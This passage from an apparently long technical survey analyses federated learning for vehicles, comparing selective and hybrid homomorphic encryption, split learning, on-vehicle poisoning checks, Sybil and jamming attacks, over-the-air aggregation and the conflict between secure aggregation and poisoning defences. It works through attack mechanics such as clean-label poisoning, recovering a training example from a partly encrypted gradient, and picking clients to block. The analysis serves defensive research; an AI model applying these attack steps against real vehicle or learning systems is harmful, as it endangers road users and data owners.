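Nodes can also use different protection methods. In *A Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Method for Heterogeneous Clients*, Negoya, Cui and colleagues (2025) have powerful devices encrypt their updates and weak ones add noise. They designed this for health data, but the same split would apply to cars and phones. *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller, 2026) cites a proof that no mechanism can optimise privacy, model quality and efficiency all at once. In the paper's own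 tests, alternating rounds of noise and encryption worked best under the strictest privacy requirements, and noise-based methods worked best under intermediate ones.

*Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (2025) describes PA-FDRL, a scheme that responds to high mobility by combining offloading decisions with a changing privacy budget. *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* is closer to common practice. It gives every car the same budget in each round, and radio contact determines only whether the car's update arrives. An operator could also use battery charge to set the level of protection. *BatteryFL* (Augello, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) already uses this reading to adapt federated learning to battery-powered devices.

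### Encrypting only the most sensitive parameters

Najjar and colleagues reduce the work of encryption by encrypting only part of each update. Each node ranks its parameters by size, which takes less computing than measuring how strongly each one affects the output. It encrypts the largest with CKKS and sends the rest unencrypted. The server adds up the encrypted and unencrypted parts separately. If the node packs 4,096 of the chosen parameters into each ciphertext, encrypting a tenth of a model with 3.4 million parameters takes about 83 ciphertexts, compared with 830 for the whole model.

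They tested four image models on small photographs in ten classes:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy when fully encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | Nearly unchanged |
| EfficientNetB0 | 4.0 million | Slightly lower |
| MobileNetV1 | 4.2 million | Noticeably lower |
| ResNet34 | 21.8 million | Nearly unchanged |

Najjar and colleagues attribute MobileNetV1's drop in accuracy to the computational overhead of encryption. But slower arithmetic doesn't make a model less accurate, so rounding errors or chance differences between runs seem more likely causes. Training took longer as the encrypted share grew, and ResNet34 slowed down most. MobileNetV2 combined good accuracy with low overhead, which makes it the most promising of the four for a car.

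These tests simulated all three clients on one server with 128 gigabytes of memory and a powerful graphics card, so the times don't show how fast the method would run on an on-board computer. The server also holds the secret key and decrypts the combined update, so this version protects cars only from eavesdroppers.

It is also unclear how much privacy partial encryption provides. In the pedestrian detector, the weight (2) is larger than the bias (−1), so ranking by size would encrypt the weight's gradient and leave the bias gradient of −0.35 readable. Its negative sign reveals the label, as before, so $p$ is 0.65 and the score is 0.6. An eavesdropper who knows the current model can then solve $2x - 1 = 0.6$ and recover the example exactly, $x = 0.8$, even though the car encrypted half of its update.

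A network with millions of parameters is much harder to solve, but an attacker who can read nine tenths of a gradient can still search for images that match that part. Najjar and colleagues report accuracy, overfitting and training time, but no reconstruction attempts on partly encrypted updates. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) notes that the evidence for selective encryption in general is almost entirely empirical.

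Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SenseCrypt*, adjust the encrypted share to each device. The server compares a node's bandwidth and processor speed with the best in its group, and the lower ratio sets the node's budget, $\alpha$. If the fastest car has the best of both, a phone with half its bandwidth and a tenth of its processor speed gets a budget of 0.1, so it encrypts at most 10 percent of its parameters. The node estimates each parameter's sensitivity by multiplying its value by its gradient, which approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. It then looks for a small set of parameters that covers at least this share of the total sensitivity:

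$$1 - C e^{-B\alpha}.$$

With the values used for small photographs, $C = 0.5$ and $B = 2$, the fastest car has to cover 93 percent of the total sensitivity and the phone 59 percent. If sensitivity is spread fairly evenly across the model, a tenth of the parameters can't cover 59 percent of it, so the phone can't meet both conditions.

In simulations with 20 clients of different speeds, *SenseCrypt* cut training time by 58 to 63 percent compared with a method that encrypts the same parameters on every device. It saved 81 to 89 percent compared with full encryption, but that baseline encrypted each parameter separately, which is much slower than packing thousands into one CKKS ciphertext. When training on small photographs, the same-parameters method took more than 33 times as long as unencrypted training, so *SenseCrypt* must still have taken at least 12 times as long. Gül and colleagues,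 however, saved no time by encrypting selectively.

Li, Yan and colleagues also attacked the weakest devices. They gave eight clients between 1 and 32 processors, and the slowest encrypted only 5.7 percent of one model and 3.1 percent of another. An attack that estimates how many examples of each class a batch contains did much worse on all eight than on a client without encryption, and it did no better when a client encrypted a smaller share. This is encouraging for phones, but the published scores measure how well the attack recovered labels, and an attacker might still recover images.

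### Hybrid homomorphic encryption

Hybrid homomorphic encryption moves most of the cost of encryption to the server. The design by Correia and colleagues works like this:

1. The node encrypts its update with PASTA, a fast cipher that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt.
2. It encrypts the short PASTA key with BFV, a homomorphic scheme for whole numbers, and sends both results to the server.
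3. The server carries out PASTA's decryption steps using the encrypted key. This turns the update into a BFV ciphertext without revealing the update or the key.
4. The server adds up the BFV ciphertexts, and the nodes decrypt the total.

They compared this with BFV alone on handwritten digits, using a model with about 8,000 parameters. Four of twelve clients trained in each round.

| Average time in seconds | Hybrid | BFV alone |
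|---|---|---|
| Encryption on the client | 0.33 | 3.18 |
| Decryption on the client | 0.42 | 2.90 |
| Client total, including 10.7 for training | 12.5 | 17.9 |
| Server total for four clients | 5,804 | 0.09 |

The client's upload became more than 2,000 times smaller. Total traffic only halved, because the server still sends the new model back as BFV ciphertexts. Accuracy was 97.6 percent, compared with 98.9 percent without encryption.

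This makes the server's work much slower. Converting one client's update took 1,451 seconds, or about 24 minutes, roughly 15,600 times as long as the entire aggregation with BFV alone. Conversion time grows in proportion to model size, so at that rate one update for the driver-monitoring model, which has 2.2 million parameters, would take about 4.6 days. Correia and colleagues suggest converting pieces of an update in parallel, but finishing ten such updates within a minute would take around 66,000 times the computing power they used.

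PASTA also works only with numbers up to 65,536. With weights rounded to eight bits, the number of clients multiplied by the number of batches each trains on can't exceed 256, so ten cars could use at most 25 batches each. All the nodes share one homomorphic key, which *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) calls a critical weakness of earlier hybrid systems.

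For now, the method suits very small models and operators who can wait hours for a round to finish. The message classifier, with 7,138 parameters, would take about 3.6 hours for ten cars.

### Moving work to the roadside unit

A roadside unit can take over work that comes after a node has protected its update. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) describes systems in which roadside units partly combine vehicles' data before a central server finishes combining it. But if a phone hands over the encryption, the roadside unit receives the update unencrypted.

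Split learning instead moves part of the training to a server. The node runs the model's first few layers on its own data, adds noise to their output, and sends the result to the server along with the labels. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the gradient the node needs to train its part. Fan and colleagues let each device choose where to split the model and how much noise to add. On a test network of four small AI computers, two Raspberry Pis and a laptop, this used up to 59 percent less energy than splitting the model at the same layer on every device.

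Heat affected the choice as much as computing power did. One of the small AI computers, in a room at 30 °C with its fan off, could run only two layers of an image model without overheating. An identical one at 20 °C with its fan on could run ten. A phone in the sun would face a similar limit.

Split learning needs a lot of bandwidth, though. In the same image model, the output for a batch was 34 megabytes after the first layer and 4 megabytes after the tenth. At 1 megabyte per second, the node would need 34 or 4 seconds to send each batch, depending on where the model is split, and would then wait for the gradient. A car that trains the driver-monitoring model by itself sends about 9 megabytes, and only after many batches. Splitting the model could therefore work for a car parked near a roadside unit, but probably not for one that passes it in under a minute.

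### A poisoning defence on each vehicle

A node can also check its own training data for poison, and Sagduyu and colleagues study when this is worth doing. In their study, each vehicle trains the small classifier of safety messages and averages its model with those of its neighbours.

The attacker first picks the features that contribute most to the classifier's decisions. For each one, it finds an extremely high value among the malicious messages, above the 99th percentile. It then writes these values into 10 percent of an attacked vehicle's benign messages and leaves their labels alone. From these examples the model learns to treat the extreme values as harmless. Later, the attacker writes the same values into malicious messages so that the classifier passes them as benign. (The term "clean-label" is a little generous here, because a message full of false values arguably no longer deserves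 the label "benign".)

To defend itself, a vehicle checks its data once, before training. It gives each message labelled benign a suspicion score, which is a weighted sum of five measurements:

| Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|
| How much closer the message is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one | 1.75 |
| Number of features with extreme values typical of malicious messages | 1.25 |
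| Number of nearly identical messages | 0.75 |
| Share of malicious messages among the 11 most similar ones | 0.5 |
| The model's error if "benign" is the correct label | 0.5 |

The vehicle flags messages that score at least 2.25 standard deviations above the average. It relabels the most suspicious ones as malicious, up to a set limit, and can delete others. In the simulations, this kept the attack's success low even when the attacker reached many vehicles, and accuracy on ordinary messages stayed about the same.

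Heavier poisoning might get past that threshold. If the poisoned messages make up a share $\epsilon$ of the total and all have the same high score, while the rest all have the same low one, the high scores lie $\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$ standard deviations above the average. This is 3 when the attacker poisons 10 percent of the messages, but only 2 when it poisons 20 percent. The defence also assumes that the attacker can corrupt a vehicle's data but doesn't control its software.

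### When defending is worth the cost

Sagduyu and colleagues model the decision as a game between one attacker and one defender. The attack succeeds with probability $r_A$ if the defender does nothing and $r_D$ if it defends. Attacking costs $c_A$ and defending costs $c_D$. The attacker's payoff is the probability of success minus its own cost, and the defender's loss is the probability of success plus its own cost.

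For example, let $r_A = 0.6$, $r_D = 0.1$, $c_A = 0.3$ and $c_D = 0.2$. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −0.3, −0.2 | −0.2, 0 |
| Don't defend | −0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

Neither side can settle on one action. If the defender always defends, attacking doesn't pay. Once the attacks stop, the defender saves money by dropping its defence, and then attacking pays again. The game therefore has only a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random with the probability that makes the other side indifferent:

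$$p_{\text{attack}} = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D} = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4, \qquad p_{\text{defend}} = \frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6 .$$

The defender then expects to lose 0.24 whether it defends or not, and the attacker expects to gain nothing. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12.

Making the defence less demanding reduces the number of attacks. If $c_D$ falls to 0.1, the attacker attacks with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, while the defender still defends with probability 0.6. A lighter check is therefore useful even if vehicles don't run it more often.

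On a phone, the same check might cost 0.6. It lowers the chance of a successful attack by only 0.5, so the phone never defends. The attacker then always attacks and gains 0.3 on average.

This result depends on measuring battery use and the harm from an attack on the same scale. The model counts a successful attack as a loss of 1. If the attack caused a crash and counted as a loss of 10, the phone should defend itself, because doing so would reduce the loss by 5 and use only 0.6 in battery.

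The model also assumes a single defender who gets the full benefit. Suppose instead that ten nodes each decide for themselves whether to defend, and that each one that does lowers the attack's chance of success by 0.05 for everyone. A car would lose 0.2 by defending and gain only 0.05, so it doesn't defend, even though its defence would be worth 0.5 to the group. The operator therefore has to require or reward poisoning checks on cars, because owners will run too few on their own.

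### Weakly protected nodes as targets

An attacker who knows which nodes have weak protection can concentrate on them. Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026), in *IntraShuffler*, tested this for privacy attacks in a system where each of 200 clients chose its own $\varepsilon$, between 0.5 and 8. The server knew each choice and used it to remove part of the noise from the updates. It then guessed what kind of data each client had, such as whether a household used most of its electricity by day or by night.

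| Client's $\varepsilon$ | Attack success | Attack success with IntraShuffler |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Above 1, up to 4 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Above 4 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Their remedy, IntraShuffler, swaps individual parameter values among clients with similar privacy levels before they reach the server. This leaves the total unchanged but breaks up each client's update. The method needs several clients at a similar privacy level, which a roadside unit with ten passing cars may not have.

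Weak protection can also help a poisoner, although Riya and colleagues didn't test this. Many systems give less noisy updates more weight in the average. Suppose ten nodes share the pedestrian detector and the server weights each one by the inverse of its noise variance. If the attacker claims to add half as much noise as the others, its share of the average rises from 10 to 31 percent. The attacker can then lower the average bias from −1 to −2 by sending −4.25, which is much harder to spot than the −11 it would otherwise need.

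The hardest case is a weak device with sensitive data. A pedestrian's phone may have recorded everywhere its owner has walked, yet it has less power to spare than a car. Very light protection may give it almost no privacy. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) tested clipping and noise on data from vehicles' motion sensors because both need little computation. With the noise multiplier $\sigma$ at 0.1, it reports an $\varepsilon$ of about 296 after 20 rounds, and its own formula gives more than 1,000. Either value is far too high to guarantee any privacy.

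Even when protection is fitted to each node, every node should have to meet a minimum level. The operator should also require signatures from all nodes and ignore nodes' claims about noise when it weights updates, so that an attacker gains nothing by posing as a weak phone. A phone that can't reach the minimum on the street could keep its data and train later, when it is charging and on Wi-Fi.

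## Whether attackers come through the radio link or as participants

A signature is the easiest protection to require from every node, since even a phone can produce one in milliseconds. It stops an attacker beside the road from replacing a car's update, but it doesn't stop a participating car from signing and sending a poisoned update of its own.

### What signatures and encryption already prevent

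IEEE 1609.2 is the standard for signing V2X messages. According to *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026), a signature proves that a message is authentic and that its sender is permitted to send that type of message. The standard also supports authenticated encryption, which hides the content and adds a short tag computed with a key that only the sender and receiver share. If anyone alters the message, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards it.

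These tools stop most tampering by outsiders. Someone who intercepts a bias of −1 can't replace it with −11 or add −10 to it, even if the update uses homomorphic encryption. They also can't read the update, so the attacker in Khowaja and colleagues' simulation could not have used it to reconstruct another car's images.

Signing updates adds little data, and the signatures are quick to check. The standard's signature scheme, ECDSA, produces 64-byte signatures, and the public key needed to check them takes another 65 bytes. Together they add less than half a percent to the message classifier's update of about 29 kilobytes. Knezevic, Nikov and Rombouts (2014), in *Low-Latency ECDSA Signature Verification*, designed a chip for cars that may receive more than 1,000 signed messages a second. The chip checks up to 27,000 signatures a second, so it would check those on ten updates in less than half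 a millisecond.

A large update travels in thousands of packets. If one signature covers the whole update, the receiver can detect a false packet only at the end, so an attacker could waste an entire transfer by inserting one. Authenticated encryption avoids this by giving each packet its own tag, typically 16 bytes long. At 1,400 bytes per packet, the driver-monitoring model needs about 6,300 packets, and the tags add roughly 100 kilobytes to its 9 megabytes.

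Signatures that could withstand a future quantum computer are much longer. In *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* (2026), a hazard warning signed with one such scheme, ML-DSA-65, is 3,442 bytes long, and signing takes 2 milliseconds. The warning has to be sent in three pieces, so if 1 percent of pieces are lost, about 3 percent of warnings are too. This is a serious drawback for short safety messages but less so for model updates, because an extra 3.4 kilobytes would lengthen the message classifier's update by 12 percent and the driver-monitoring model's by 0.04 percent.

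### Vehicles with valid credentials

In the basic attack by Al Mallah and colleagues, an authorised vehicle repeatedly drives through the roadside unit's area and sends random updates. In their Sybil attack, the vehicle also volunteers under several false identities and sends a separate random update for each one the roadside unit selects.

False identities help an attacker most when the roadside unit can't use every volunteer. Suppose 40 cars are in range and the unit picks ten at random. An attacker with one identity has a 25 percent chance of being picked. If it adds nine false identities, the chance that at least one is picked rises to 92 percent, and on average it supplies two of the ten updates.

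Al Mallah and colleagues tested both attacks on a model that predicts the average speed on each stretch of road in downtown Toronto during the morning peak. Ten vehicles trained in each round, or every vehicle in range if there were fewer than ten. The table shows how much each attack increased the model's typical error.

| Traffic | One identity | Several identities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.115 km/h | +0.22 km/h |
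| Dense | +0.025 km/h | +0.045 km/h |

In dense traffic the roadside unit often passed over the single attacker, which explains the small effect. The pattern is plausible, but the size of the damage is unclear because the units are uncertain. If the errors are in km/h, an extra 0.22 would be harmless, since speeds ranged from 0 to 80 km/h. But the error without an attack would then be only about 0.005 km/h, which is implausibly precise for a traffic forecast. The values may instead be on a scale from 0 to 1, in which case 0.22 would mean about 18 km/h. The figures for all traffic combined are also inconsistent. The reported increase is 0.16 for one identity and 0.15 for several, yet the Sybil attack is described as worse by 0.04.

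Al Mallah and colleagues argue that a better aggregation rule can't catch these attackers, because the attack consists of constantly sending irrelevant models rather than any single malicious update. They report no test of this, and it is probably wrong for a single attacker, since a median easily discards random numbers from a minority. The Sybil attack is more dangerous because it can give one attacker a majority of the updates. If five cars are in range and one of them adds five false identities, the roadside unit selects all ten and the attacker supplies six of the updates. If all six contain a bias of −11, the median is also −11.

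They also suggest that an attacker could obtain another vehicle's credentials by intercepting its messages. Under IEEE 1609.2 this shouldn't work, because a signed message reveals the sender's certificate but not the private key, which stays in the car's hardware module. The attacker would have to break into a car to use its key, and with that much access could poison the car's updates directly.

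Certificates meant to protect drivers' privacy may make false identities easier to create. If a car holds several certificates valid at the same time, it can pose as several participants without stealing any credentials. The certificate authority could instead issue each car a single training credential per day, but the roadside unit could then link all the updates the car sends that day. Another option, which Al Mallah and colleagues leave for future work, is to locate the transmitters, because if the signals of six supposed cars all come from the same spot, they probably come from one car.

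### Blocking updates without reading them

Signatures and encryption cannot guarantee that a message arrives. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who blocks selected updates, for example by taking over a router or jamming the radio near certain clients (their word for nodes). When traffic is encrypted, the attacker can see who sends an update but not its contents. The attacker also takes part in training and so receives every new global model.

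That is enough to find the clients that matter most for a particular class:

1. After each round, the attacker tests the old and new global models on its own examples of the class and records how much the error fell.
2. It credits this improvement to every client that took part in the round.
3. After about 30 rounds, it averages the credit for each client. Those with the highest averages probably hold many examples of the class.
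4. It blocks these clients' updates from then on and keeps refining the list.

In one test, 60 clients learned to sort short texts into 14 classes. Fifteen of them held examples of the target class, and ten clients took part in each round. The attacker blocked five clients and, in the combined attack, also controlled five that sent scaled-up poisoned updates. The table gives the final accuracy on the target class, in percent.

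| | Readable traffic | Encrypted traffic | Encrypted, and server sees only the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Blocking | 17 | 22 | 32 |
| Blocking, with the server's defence | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| Blocking and poisoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both attacks, with clipping only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both attacks, with the server's defence only | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both attacks, with clipping and the defence | 94 | 95 | 93 |

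Encryption made little difference. The attack was also hard to notice, because blocking clients reduced overall accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent when traffic was encrypted. The attacker had to choose the right clients to block. In a similar test on another class, blocking five random clients left accuracy at 54 percent, about the same as without an attack, while blocking five chosen ones cut it to 6 percent.

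To defend the class, the server uses the attacker's method to work out which clients improve it, then doubles their chance of selection. Accuracy was higher than without an attack because few clients held the class, and the server now received their updates more often. The defence needs examples of the class that the attacker wants to damage, so the server has to guess which classes are at risk. The defence could also favour an attacker who first sends useful updates to be selected more often.

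On the road, the important clients might be the few cars that drive at night. Blocking their updates would leave the pedestrian detector poor at recognising people in the dark, and the roadside unit would probably treat the cars as out of range. But the attacker would have to recognise the same cars over dozens of rounds, which is difficult when they change certificates and pass by in under a minute. The defence also has to recognise the same cars, and a roadside unit with only ten cars in range has no spare clients to choose from. Both the attack and the defence are better suited to a city-wide server.

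### Jamming vehicles and poisoning their data

In a network without a server, jamming can at worst force every vehicle to train alone. Demir and colleagues measured the effect on the safety-message classifier. Jamming the 50 vehicles that were most accurate when sharing reduced average accuracy from 80.0 to 74.1 percent, and jamming every vehicle reduced it to 68.1 percent. The worst-off vehicle's accuracy dropped from 70 to 47 percent. They assume that the attacker uses directional transmissions, which would leave safety messages to other vehicles undisturbed.

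They then combined jamming with flipped training labels. The table gives average accuracy in percent when the attacker flipped every label on the poisoned vehicles.

| Vehicles poisoned | None jammed | 25 jammed | 47 jammed | 70 jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| 47 | 66.2 | 48.4 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| 70 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 52.6 |

The drop in accuracy from 66.2 to 48.4 percent depends on the attacker knowing which vehicles learn best. When the attacker instead chose 47 vehicles by their number of neighbours, poisoning alone reduced accuracy to 64.1 percent, while poisoning and jamming the same vehicles reduced it to 64.9 percent. Jamming a poisoned vehicle also keeps its bad model from spreading, so the two attacks partly cancel out, and an attacker who has already corrupted a car's data usually does more damage without jamming its radio.

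### What eavesdroppers gain

An attacker that overhears honest updates learns how much they normally vary and can keep its own poisoned update within that range. In *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues), the attacker is a legitimate participant that listens to the other nodes' models. It learns how those models relate to one another and generates a harmful model that fits the pattern, without using any training data. The attack gradually pushed accuracy below 50 percent on standard image tasks, and checks based on the distance between models failed to detect the attacker.

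The attack depends on reading other nodes' updates, which authenticated encryption should prevent. Li and colleagues reply that earlier researchers have deciphered some encrypted information from limited initial data, but that is a weak reason to expect an attacker to break a well-implemented modern cipher. It is more concerning that attackers may not need to overhear anything. In Mouri and colleagues' tests, attackers did great damage by estimating a safe range from changes in the global model, which every participant receives.

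Encrypted traffic still reveals the size and timing of packets. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used these to work out what kind of neural network a device was training. They recorded Wi-Fi traffic between a server and three devices (a small AI computer, a laptop and a MacBook) and trained classifiers to recognise convolutional networks, which are common for images, and recurrent networks, which are common for sequences. Convolutional networks produced occasional large bursts, while recurrent networks exchanged smaller amounts of data more regularly.

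The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1. When the classifiers had seen all the model types before, F1 was 0.99 for convolutional networks and 0.98 for recurrent networks. It fell to about 0.91 and 0.88 when the test included unfamiliar types.

The method from Shuvo and colleagues doesn't reveal the values in an update. Every participant already knows the model's structure, so the method helps only outsiders, who might use it to choose which connections to slow down. It worked best with at least four minutes of traffic and did worse with one minute, which is about as long as a car stays near a roadside unit. Shuvo and colleagues also assume that each device keeps the same network address.

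Even so, an update's size alone would often identify the model, since a 29-kilobyte update is easy to tell from a 9-megabyte one. Nodes can hide the difference by padding their updates to a common length, but that would make the small update about 300 times longer.

### Updates that add up in the air

So far, each update has arrived as a separate message. In over-the-air aggregation, all nodes transmit at the same time and on the same frequency, and their radio signals add up on the way. Each node encodes its numbers as signal strengths and adjusts its power so that all signals arrive at the same scale. The aggregator then receives

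$$y = c \sum_{n} m_n + z ,$$

where $m_n$ is the change that node $n$ wants to make to the model, $c$ is a common scaling factor and $z$ is radio noise. Dividing by $c$ and by the number of nodes gives the average. Ten updates take one time slot instead of ten.

This removes the protection described at the start of the section, because a signature covers the exact bits of one message and the aggregator never receives those bits. Suppose ten honest cars all send a change of 0 for the pedestrian detector's bias, and a transmitter beside the road adds −10 in the same slot. The average change is −1, the bias falls to −2, and the detector misses the person behind the van. The attacker needs no credentials. Adding an exact value requires precise timing and knowledge of the attacker's own radio channel, but adding random interference is much easier.

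Sifaou and Li (2022), in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, respond by splitting the nodes into $G$ random groups, each with its own time slot. The aggregator receives one average per group, $u_g$, and takes their geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_z \sum_{g=1}^{G} \lVert z - u_g \rVert .$$

For a single number, this is the ordinary median. Suppose ten participating cars form five pairs, and one car sends −10 while the others send 0. Its pair averages −5 and the other four pairs average 0, so the median change is 0. The method takes five slots and works as long as there are fewer attackers than half the number of groups, so it can withstand two here. Sending every update separately would take ten slots, but the median could then withstand up to four attackers.

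An outside transmitter, however, isn't limited to one group, so it can send in all five slots and shift every average, which also shifts the median.

Uneven data also lower accuracy here, even without an attack. When each node had only certain handwritten digits, a small image network reached 66 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent on evenly mixed data. Sifaou and Li replace the group averages with averages of three randomly chosen ones, which makes them more alike and raised accuracy to 94 percent. But a single bad group can now contaminate three of the new averages, so the guarantee holds only if attackers number fewer than a sixth of the groups, which means that with five groups it doesn't cover even one attacker.

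*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) computes the geometric median of individual models without receiving them separately. The server broadcasts a guess of the median, and each node weights its own model by one divided by its distance from that guess, with a minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero. All nodes then transmit their weighted models and their weights simultaneously, so the server receives only the sums. It divides the sum of the weighted models by the sum of the weights to get a better guess, and repeats this until the result settles, so a round takes several transmissions.

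If the minimum distance is 0.1 and the first guess for the bias is −1, the nine honest cars, at −1, each get a weight of 10, and the attacker, at −11, should get 0.1. The next guess is then (−90 − 1.1) / 90.1 = −1.01, so the attacker has almost no effect. But the attacker calculates its own weight, and if it also claims 10, the next guess becomes (−90 − 110) / 100 = −2, the same as with plain averaging. A limit on transmit power could reduce this effect, but only if the attacker's radio stays within the limit.

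Backdoors are harder still to stop, because a few attackers can spread across most of the groups. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems*, use simultaneous transmission only for nodes that look trustworthy. Each round works as follows:

1. Every node reports a few measurements of its update. For images, these are its direction and length relative to the global model, and how much of it is concentrated in the largest 1 percent of parameters.
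2. The server combines them into a trust score. It accepts the top 50 percent of nodes, marks the next 30 percent as suspicious and excludes the rest.
3. The accepted nodes transmit together, while the suspicious ones send their updates separately.
4. The server compares the suspicious updates layer by layer with the accepted average, and admits those that look normal in at least 60 percent of layers.
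5. Nodes build up a reputation by taking part, and after a warm-up period the server drops those whose reputation is unusually low.

The test used 20 nodes, six of them malicious, and small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, where chance would produce 10 percent. The grouping method sorts nodes into five groups and keeps the three whose averages best match a clean reference.

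| Attack | No defence | Grouping | Two-stage defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up update of limited length | 95.5 | 96.9 | 10.9 |
| Update kept close to honest ones | 88.5 | 87.3 | 9.6 |
| Update kept in a similar direction | 83.1 | 80.3 | 9.3 |
| Neurotoxin | 76.6 | 76.7 | 11.2 |

Grouping's failure is unsurprising, because if the server forms random groups of four from these 20 nodes, only about one group in five contains no attacker, yet the method keeps three groups. The two-stage defence barely changed accuracy on ordinary images, and a round took 20.9 seconds, compared with 17.1 for grouping. Inspecting layers separately was important, because Neurotoxin still succeeded 62 percent of the time when the server examined each suspicious update as a whole.

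The weak point is the first step, where Ma and colleagues assume that a malicious node can shape its update but reports its measurements truthfully through a trusted or authenticated interface. Authentication proves only which node sent the measurements. A node that controls its own software could report harmless values, join the accepted group and then transmit something else, and the server would never see that transmission separately. The defence also doesn't prevent an outsider from transmitting during the accepted group's slot.

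The time saved by sending updates all at once may not justify these risks for a roadside unit. At 1 megabyte per second, ten separate updates of the message classifier take about 0.3 seconds to send. Ten updates of the driver-monitoring model take about a minute and a half, so sending them all at once would save much more time. But Huang and colleagues assume that a whole update can be sent before the radio channel changes, which limits their method to models with at most a few tens of thousands of parameters. The driver-monitoring model has 2.2 million parameters, and a moving car's channel changes especially fast.

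## Whether privacy protection stops poisoning or hides it

Suppose a roadside unit trains the pedestrian detector with secure aggregation, so it sees only the sum of the biases sent by ten cars. In one round, nine cars send −1 and an attacker sends −11. In another, all ten cars are honest and send −2 to reduce false alarms caused by signposts. Both rounds sum to −20, so the unit cannot tell which one included the attack.

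| Round | Nine cars | Tenth car | Sum | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an attacker | −1 each | −11 | −20 | −2 | −1 |
| All honest | −2 each | −2 | −20 | −2 | −2 |

The roadside unit receives −20 in both rounds, so it has to treat them the same way. If it accepts the −2 produced by the honest cars, it also accepts the −2 produced by the attacker. The median gives the right answer in both rounds, but computing it requires the ten separate values.

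*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes privacy protection and defence against poisoning as conflicting goals. Privacy methods are meant to make updates indistinguishable, while defences against poisoning rely on differences between them. For example, *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores each node's update by its distance from a trusted model and by how unequally it treats groups such as men and women. A server that sees only the sum of the updates cannot compute either score.

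The roadside unit could still test the averaged model on clean images and discard the round if the error jumps, though this test would miss a backdoor. Discarding the round would also throw away nine honest updates without identifying who sent the bad one, and an attacker who joined every round could stop training altogether.

### Encryption, noise and robust rules in one test

Gül and colleagues compared these protections on their model for recognising distracted drivers, which six nodes trained for 120 rounds. In the poisoning test, two of the nodes were malicious and mixed an honest update with one that pushes the model towards "phone call, right hand" when a trigger appears in the image. In the interception test, an attacker replaced updates in transit between the nodes and the server.

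The selective encryption in the table covers only parameters whose change exceeds a threshold. Accuracy is the average percentage over three runs, and the times are for 120 rounds without an attack.

| Protection | No attack | Intercepted | Poisoned | Time in seconds | Compared with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 379 | 1.0 |
| Clipping and noise | 80.0 | 10.4 | 74.0 | 8,848 | 23.4 |
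| Full encryption | 95.8 | 94.8 | 13.8 | 1,238 | 3.3 |
| Selective encryption | 95.8 | 95.0 | 14.0 | 1,254 | 3.3 |
| Noise and selective encryption | 82.2 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 9,588 | 25.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 356 | 0.9 |
| Krum | 84.4 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 355 | 0.9 |

Encryption did almost nothing against the malicious nodes, as the two rounds above would suggest, because the server added their encrypted updates to the sum along with everyone else's. Trimmed mean worked best. It took no extra time and lost only 3 points of accuracy under poisoning, but it gives the nodes no privacy from the server.

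With noise, accuracy stayed at 74.0 percent, which Gül and colleagues attribute to clipping. Clipping works only if the malicious nodes clip their own updates, because the server can't read or clip updates that are encrypted.

The poisoning attack was also unusually crude in its effect. With plain averaging, the attack success rate was 0 percent, and the average F1 score over the ten classes was 1.9 percent. A model that gives the same answer for every image would also score 1.9 percent if that answer were right 10.4 percent of the time. The attack apparently broke the model instead of planting a backdoor, so the table shows how the protections cope with gross disruption but provides little evidence about subtle attacks.

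Some of the smaller differences are hard to explain. Krum was 8 points more accurate under interception than without an attack, even though the standard deviation between runs was below 1.5 points. Krum's guarantee covers only one attacker among six nodes, so its good result against two attackers was partly luck.

### What the interception test leaves open

Under interception, accuracy was 94.8 percent with encryption and 10.4 percent with plain averaging, but Gül and colleagues did not test plain averaging over an authenticated link. With ordinary signatures or authenticated encryption, the server would have rejected the replaced updates, and the model probably wouldn't have collapsed.

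It is also unclear why the encrypted versions withstood the attack, since the attacker could have encrypted false updates with the same public key. The server checks for jumps in the model's error on clean images, which may explain the result, but this check requires the decrypted model, and in the published algorithm only the nodes hold the decryption key. Trimmed mean and Krum withstood interception without encryption.

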